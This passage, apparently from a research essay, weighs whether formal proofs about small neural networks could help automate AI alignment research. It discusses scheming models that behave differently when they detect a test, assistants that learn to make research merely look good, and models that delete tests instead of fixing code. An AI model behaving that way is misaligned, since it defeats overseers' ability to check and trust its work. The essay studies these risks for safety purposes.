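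A grader could come closer to measuring the other virtues by using one explanation to prove several theorems. Gross and colleagues note that their method extends easily to other input distributions and, with a little more work, to the network's loss. The assistant would submit its certificate before the grader chose which measure of performance to bound and on which distribution. A certificate tuned to one theorem would do badly on the others. This would require a more general soundness proof, which is harder to write, and the bounds would probably be weaker.

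Filan suggested that someone might train a model to produce compact proofs, then read one and feel they had learned nothing. Gross replied that a sufficiently short proof would at least show that a compact explanation exists, leaving the problem of translating the mathematics into terms people can follow. He is optimistic about the translation, but nobody has tested it on a proof that an AI system found.

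### From small networks to large ones

A model that became good at Max-of-K might have learned only to prove things about Max-of-K. The closest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who tested their trained models on verification problems outside the training sets. The table gives the share of problems for which the models wrote a correct program and its proof.

| New problems | Before training | After training |
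|---|---|---|
| Same language and verifier, similar problems | 67.9% | 92.4% |
| Same language and verifier, different kind of problem | 40.7% | 54.4% |
| New language and new verifier | 17.2% | 36.6% |

So some of the skill carries over, but the final success rate falls as the problems get further from the training data. All of these problems were short programming exercises, so the results aren't evidence about much larger ones. Proofs about large networks may also need different methods, because working on a one-layer network gives no practice in keeping error terms from growing with depth. *Evaluating Explanations* describes scaling compact proofs to much larger models as an unsolved problem.

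Developers could supply harder networks in stages, first with longer inputs, then with ReLU neurons and more layers, and finally with training on several tasks at once. To compare scores across network sizes, they could use a target that Gross proposed to Filan. Brute force takes roughly as many steps as the number of weights times the number of inputs. Checking an ideal explanation would take only as many steps as their sum, because the checker would go through the weights once and the inputs once. The proof about modular addition came close to this for the part of the network it covered, so the target is within reach for at least some nonlinear layers. To find out whether an assistant had learned a general skill, its developers could leave one whole kind of network, such as those for group arithmetic, out of training and then test the assistant on that kind.

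## Does automatic checking favor capabilities research over alignment research?

Many people worry that automation will do more for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, than for alignment research. The worry rests on three premises:

- AI systems improve fastest at tasks whose results a machine can check.
- Capabilities research consists mostly of such tasks, because its targets are easy to measure.
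- Alignment research contains few such tasks.

If all three are true, automation will widen the gap between what AI systems can do and what people know about making them safe.

The premise about fast improvement has good support. Developers can train a model directly on a checker's verdict, which is a large part of how models became good at mathematics and programming. Even without such training, developers can keep adjusting a model until it does a task well, as long as they can tell when it has. Models have also become good at some tasks that no program can check, such as writing. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that people judge writing fairly reliably, so human feedback works there. They don't expect it to work for much of alignment research.

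### Fuzzy tasks and unsafe tests

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which each generation of AI research assistants helps human researchers study the next. Before deploying a new generation, the researchers estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, they deploy the new assistants, which then help assess their successors. The paper assumes that the current assistants are not scheming, and argues that people could still confidently deploy a misaligned system.

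This is because the estimate depends on fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

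Capabilities researchers can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model would cause serious harm, and they can't safely find out by deploying it. They measure proxies instead, such as how honestly the model answers in a test, or whether a technique works on a weaker model. Someone then has to judge how far these results apply to the real system. Even tasks that seem well defined require such judgments. For example, an assistant that searches a model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

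Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the same institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but may not predict its effects in the body. In capabilities research the trade-off is mild. A document about company culture is hard to judge by itself, but its effects may eventually show up in profits, and a good research idea eventually shows up in benchmark scores. Mistakes cost money or cause legal trouble. Griffin claims only that this feedback is safe, not that automating capabilities research is. In alignment research, by contrast, the direct test of a method for superintelligence would be to deploy the superintelligence and see whether a catastrophe follows. The safe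 alternative is to reward research that looks good to human reviewers, but this mostly teaches an assistant to make its research look good.

Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an assistant's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Models also make mistakes that people rarely would, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which could alert the model that it is being tested. In most fields, later work exposes such errors, but in alignment, a system that people wrongly believed to be safe could do catastrophic damage first.

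This can happen even if the assistants are not deceptive. In a forum comment, Wei Dai distinguishes assistants that don't really try to solve a problem from assistants that try and fail. People already notice a lack of effort, because it also affects easy tasks. Dai suggests that trying and failing could be more dangerous, since the assistant may produce a solution that looks good both to people and to itself.

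### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more hopeful case in April 2025. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. People can judge some work by whether it improves a single number. In ordinary science, they rely on experiments, predictions and mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people can only think and argue, and their record of reaching agreement is poor. The label depends on what tests are available, so relativity doesn't count as conceptual research even though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because people could check its mathematics and predictions.

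By this standard, much alignment research is ordinary science, and it has some advantages over biology. Researchers can read and change every number inside a model, and they can repeat an experiment quickly. Carlsmith would automate this kind of work first, then use it to improve the methods for evaluating other alignment research. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence of how it would do on level 3. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments like this.

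A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that the evidence may mislead, because a model that has learned to do good alignment research and one that has learned to impress human judges could perform equally well at levels 1 and 2 and differ only at level 3. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem for any attempt to train on easy tasks and hope for success on hard ones, because nobody can measure how well the skill carries over without a way to grade the hard task.

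Carlsmith relies mainly on experiments and regards formal methods as less central to alignment. Theorems about trained networks would give formal methods a larger role. Checking such a theorem doesn't require deploying a dangerous system, because the proof concerns a fixed list of weights. In Griffin's terms, the feedback is safe, and how direct it is depends on how relevant the theorem is. For an aircraft controller it can be fairly direct, since speeds and distances define the danger. For Max-of-K it is indirect, since a network that finds the largest of four numbers isn't considered dangerous.

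Small networks could also help with the fuzzy tasks by supplying known answers. Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to test oversight methods, such as debate between two AI systems before a human judge, on questions that are hard for the judge but have known answers. They suggest using questions that only experts can judge and finished research projects that the models haven't seen. The group-arithmetic networks could be a third source of such questions, because experiments on one of them seemed to support an explanation that can't be true. Researchers could show judges these experiments, let AI systems argue about them, and count how many judges accept the false explanation.

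Another commenter argued that even ordinary science depends on noticing when a measurement doesn't measure what people think it does. In the commenter's example, some sources say the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters in about 1 millisecond, and others say about 10. Repeating the measurements would confirm both numbers, but the commenter thinks the shorter time is actually how long the chemical takes to diffuse out of the gap between two cells. Carlsmith replied that people could probably test this explanation if an AI system suggested it. The commenter then said that people can usually check an omission an assistant points out in an analysis, but that they have nothing to check when it says the analysis is missing nothing.

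Formal verification partly solves this problem. If a proof that an output never exceeds 1.5 passes checking, then no one has missed a counterexample. But the proof doesn't show that the specification includes everything that matters.

### Honesty has no formal specification

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains Hypothesis, a software testing tool used by about a million programmers, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal methods have substantial difficulty with the gaps between the properties people care about, the specification, the program and the real world. If someone proves an AI system safe relative to a formal model of the world, someone still has to show that the model is accurate. One proposal, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, would require proof that the DNA made by synthesis machines is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take about a thousand years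 of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows enough about the body to write the specification.

Honesty is also hard to define for a neural network. A statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false, and nobody has exactly defined what it means for a network to believe something. Scheming is just as hard to define, because it involves a hidden goal.

One answer is that a theorem can be useful without mentioning honesty. For example, a bound on how far a sparse autoencoder can be from the layer it copies compares two exactly defined functions, and it helps an auditor decide how much to trust the autoencoder's features. Moving the problem from the weights to the specification can also be progress, because a one-line specification is easier to read than a million weights, as long as the line expresses what people mean.

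Another answer is to specify a symptom of scheming. A scheming model would presumably behave differently when it believed nobody was watching, so a specification could require that the model make the same decision whether or not its input contains a sentence announcing a test. Somani proved a similar invariance for small circuits, and network verifiers have a new format for properties that compare two runs. But a model could recognize a test in countless other ways. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can already tell who wrote a text from subtle clues. A model that made the same bad decision with or without that sentence would also satisfy the specification.

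Gross and ARC would have a second AI system decide whether an output is safe or catastrophic. This gives the theorem or estimate an exact target, but someone still has to judge whether the second system is right. The objection therefore holds for honesty and scheming themselves, though proofs can cover the tools people use to look for them and particular behaviors that might reveal them.

### From small networks to large ones

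People were arguing about scale before anyone had published a compact proof. In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee who had studied software verification offered $1,000 to anyone who could solve a problem he considered far easier than proving an advanced AI system safe. The problem involved an EfficientNet, a standard type of image classifier, trained to recognize handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. Solvers had to prove how much the probability of some digit could change between two images that differed only in the last bit of one pixel. The proof had to be finished before 2023, allow for floating-point rounding and avoid running the network. He also offered to bet that nobody would prove anything comparable about a GPT-3-class model by 2040.

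The rules allowed contestants to set the weights themselves, and one participant saw that the first steps of a network could turn any picture into pure black and white. The software rescales each pixel's value from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. Suppose the first layer multiplies the rescaled value by the smallest positive number that the 32-bit format can represent. The computer then rounds the result to 0 if the original value was 127 or less, and to that smallest number if it was 128 or more. The next step scales the smallest number back up to 1. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so changing only the last bit never moves a pixel from one group to the other. The largest possible change in probability is therefore exactly 0.

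The employee said he would pay if the trick worked, but added that it was quite unlike any safety proof people care about. The trick makes the theorem easy by discarding nearly all the information in the image. It also depends entirely on rounding, which most proofs about networks ignore.

A defender of theory answered that the challenge concerned the wrong kind of theorem. Researchers could design systems that are easier to reason about, or prove general facts about whole classes of designs. They could also build a system in which a rigorous part checks an untrustworthy part's proposals before they are carried out. If people couldn't prove a theorem, they might still be able to state it and let an AI system try to prove it. The employee agreed that people will need to be able to state theorems about advanced AI, but thought this was far from enough. He doubted that proofs about simplified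 systems could give reliable guarantees about large models with complex behavior.

Later work has partly supported each of them. Verifiers now handle some networks with 138 million weights, including on problems with single-pixel changes. But those proofs start from one particular image, while the challenge asked about every possible pair. Somani showed that redesigning a model can make one circuit provable at GPT-2 scale. Nobody has a non-vacuous bound on the behavior of a whole, unmodified language model, and worst-case errors still grow with every layer. In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds called formal verification completely intractable even for models with a few billion weights.

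The best argument for working on small networks is that the methods may carry over to larger ones even if the theorems don't. The approach behind the Max-of-K proofs also worked for modular and group arithmetic, although people had to find a new explanation for each kind of network and new ways to bound its errors. An assistant that learned to find such explanations in many small networks might find some in larger ones. The evidence for this is thin, since in program verification such skills transfer only partly to new kinds of problems.

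Under Carlsmith's plan, people would also not have to prove anything about a superintelligence themselves. They would build AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the top human experts, then solve the remaining problems with those systems' help. But the first such systems would probably be among the largest models of their time, and today's proofs only work for far smaller models.

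### Combining results into a judgment about safety

If assistants could prove many relevant theorems about a large model, someone would still have to combine them with other evidence to decide whether the model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think this step could go badly wrong even if every result is correct, because the results may share an assumption.

Suppose people start with even odds that a new model is scheming, and ten studies look for signs of it. Each study has a 50% chance of missing the signs if the model is scheming, and always finds nothing if it isn't. If the studies' chances of missing the signs are independent, the probability that all ten would miss a scheming model is 1/1,024. So if all ten find nothing, the probability that the model is scheming falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

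Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case every study would miss the scheming. The probability that all ten miss it becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101

and the probability that the model is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. That is more than 90 times the first estimate. Ten more studies based on the same theory would lower it only from 9.2% to 9.1%, so producing more research faster would hardly help.

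Shared assumptions can also be hard to detect. Results from assistants with the same weights may contain the same mistakes, and human reviewers have biases in common. Checking results in pairs isn't always enough. For example, if three results are each wrong half the time and the number of wrong ones is always odd, any two look independent, but the three are never all right. If all three were independent, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all are right. The dependence between results can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

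Proofs make part of this problem easier. A theorem about every input in a range can replace many separate experiments, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that combining evidence is simpler when there are fewer pieces. A proof assistant can also list the axioms behind each theorem. In another online discussion, someone proposed formalizing the main argument for each approach to alignment and making a table of the assumptions each one needs, so that shared assumptions would be easy to see. But a proof assistant doesn't check whether assumptions are true, and the table would leave out any that nobody had thought to write down.

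Proofs can also share hidden dependencies. If a hundred certified bounds come from one network verifier, a single bug in it could invalidate them all. Reliance on one verifier is easier to fix than reliance on a shared theory, because people can check the same certificates with several independently written programs.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a way to grade part of the work of combining evidence. One assistant would condense a large body of research into a few new and especially informative results. A second assistant would see only these results and try to predict the conclusions of the original studies, and the first assistant would be scored on how well the second did. People could then review a handful of results instead of thousands. However, the score would measure how well the results capture the research, so they could receive a perfect score even if they reproduced a mistake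 that all of the studies share.

Carlsmith accepts that assessing safety is partly conceptual work, but he doesn't think it always requires philosophical breakthroughs. Engineers routinely judge that a new rocket or nuclear plant is safe before they run it, because they understand such systems well enough to predict how they will behave in conditions that haven't been tested. Theorems about networks could become part of a similar understanding of AI, but until people have that understanding, judging how much a set of theorems shows about a deployed model will remain a fuzzy task.

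### Training on proofs also improves general ability

A model that learns to prove things about networks will probably also get better at mathematics and programming, skills that capabilities researchers can use. The explanations it finds could also help people build cheaper networks, as a commenter on Christiano's plans for ARC warned.

The best answer is that AI companies will train models to write proofs in any case. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* gives two reasons to expect this. Lean checks proofs fully automatically, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning, and companies want to rewrite important software so that it is secure by construction. If models are going to practice on millions of theorems anyway, adding some about trained networks should have little effect on their general ability. It could do more to improve their ability to analyze networks,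 because practice on ordinary mathematics doesn't include messy weights or approximate patterns.

This answer is weaker if theorems about networks are unusually good practice, or if alignment researchers develop training methods that companies then use for everything. Carlsmith sees a benefit in the overlap, because companies also need to evaluate work that is hard to check, such as a business strategy or a new approach to curing cancer, and so have a commercial reason to develop methods that alignment researchers could use. He adds that those methods might arrive too late, because companies may automate capabilities research well before the rest of science.

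### How far the gap could close

Proofs about neural networks weaken only the premise that alignment research has few tasks a machine can check. Training AI on these proofs would still rely on the premise that AI improves quickly at such tasks.

The premise about capabilities research also holds, with some qualification. Choosing a promising research direction is fuzzy in any field, and models also cheat on programming tasks that matter to capabilities researchers. Carlsmith expects such problems to slow capabilities research too. One commenter replied that most of these failures become apparent on their own. If a model deletes the tests instead of fixing the program, someone eventually notices that the program still doesn't work.

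A rough calculation shows how much more checkable alignment work could achieve. Suppose AI assistants make checkable work ten times faster. If p is the checkable share of a field's work and r is how many times faster the rest becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (p/10 + (1 − p)/r)

The shares in the table are invented for illustration.

| Field | Checkable share | Speed-up of the rest | Overall speed-up |
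|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 80% | none | 3.6 times |
| Alignment research | 20% | none | 1.2 times |
| Alignment research | 40% | none | 1.6 times |
| Alignment research | 20% | 2 times | 2.4 times |
| Alignment research | 40% | 2 times | 2.9 times |

With these numbers, doubling the checkable share of alignment research helps less than doubling the speed of the fuzzy part. Theorems about networks would therefore be most useful if they also helped people with the fuzzy part, for example by making interpretability tools more trustworthy or supplying test cases for oversight. But the formula ignores quality. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about wrong conclusions that nobody notices than about slow fuzzy work, and faster work could make such errors more common.

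Griffin adds that a better test than comparing speeds is whether people solve alignment for each level of capability before AI systems reach it. If alignment continues to lack safe feedback while AI systems improve themselves, automated alignment research could fail even if the alignment problem is solvable.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that capabilities research might always be easier to automate than alignment research, because capabilities researchers can try again after a failure and can always fall back on measures such as revenue or, later, the world's output of computer chips. If so, no amount of effort on automating alignment will change that. Carlsmith replied that this is very possible. He considers it extremely important to hold back capabilities research, even if people manage to automate alignment research.
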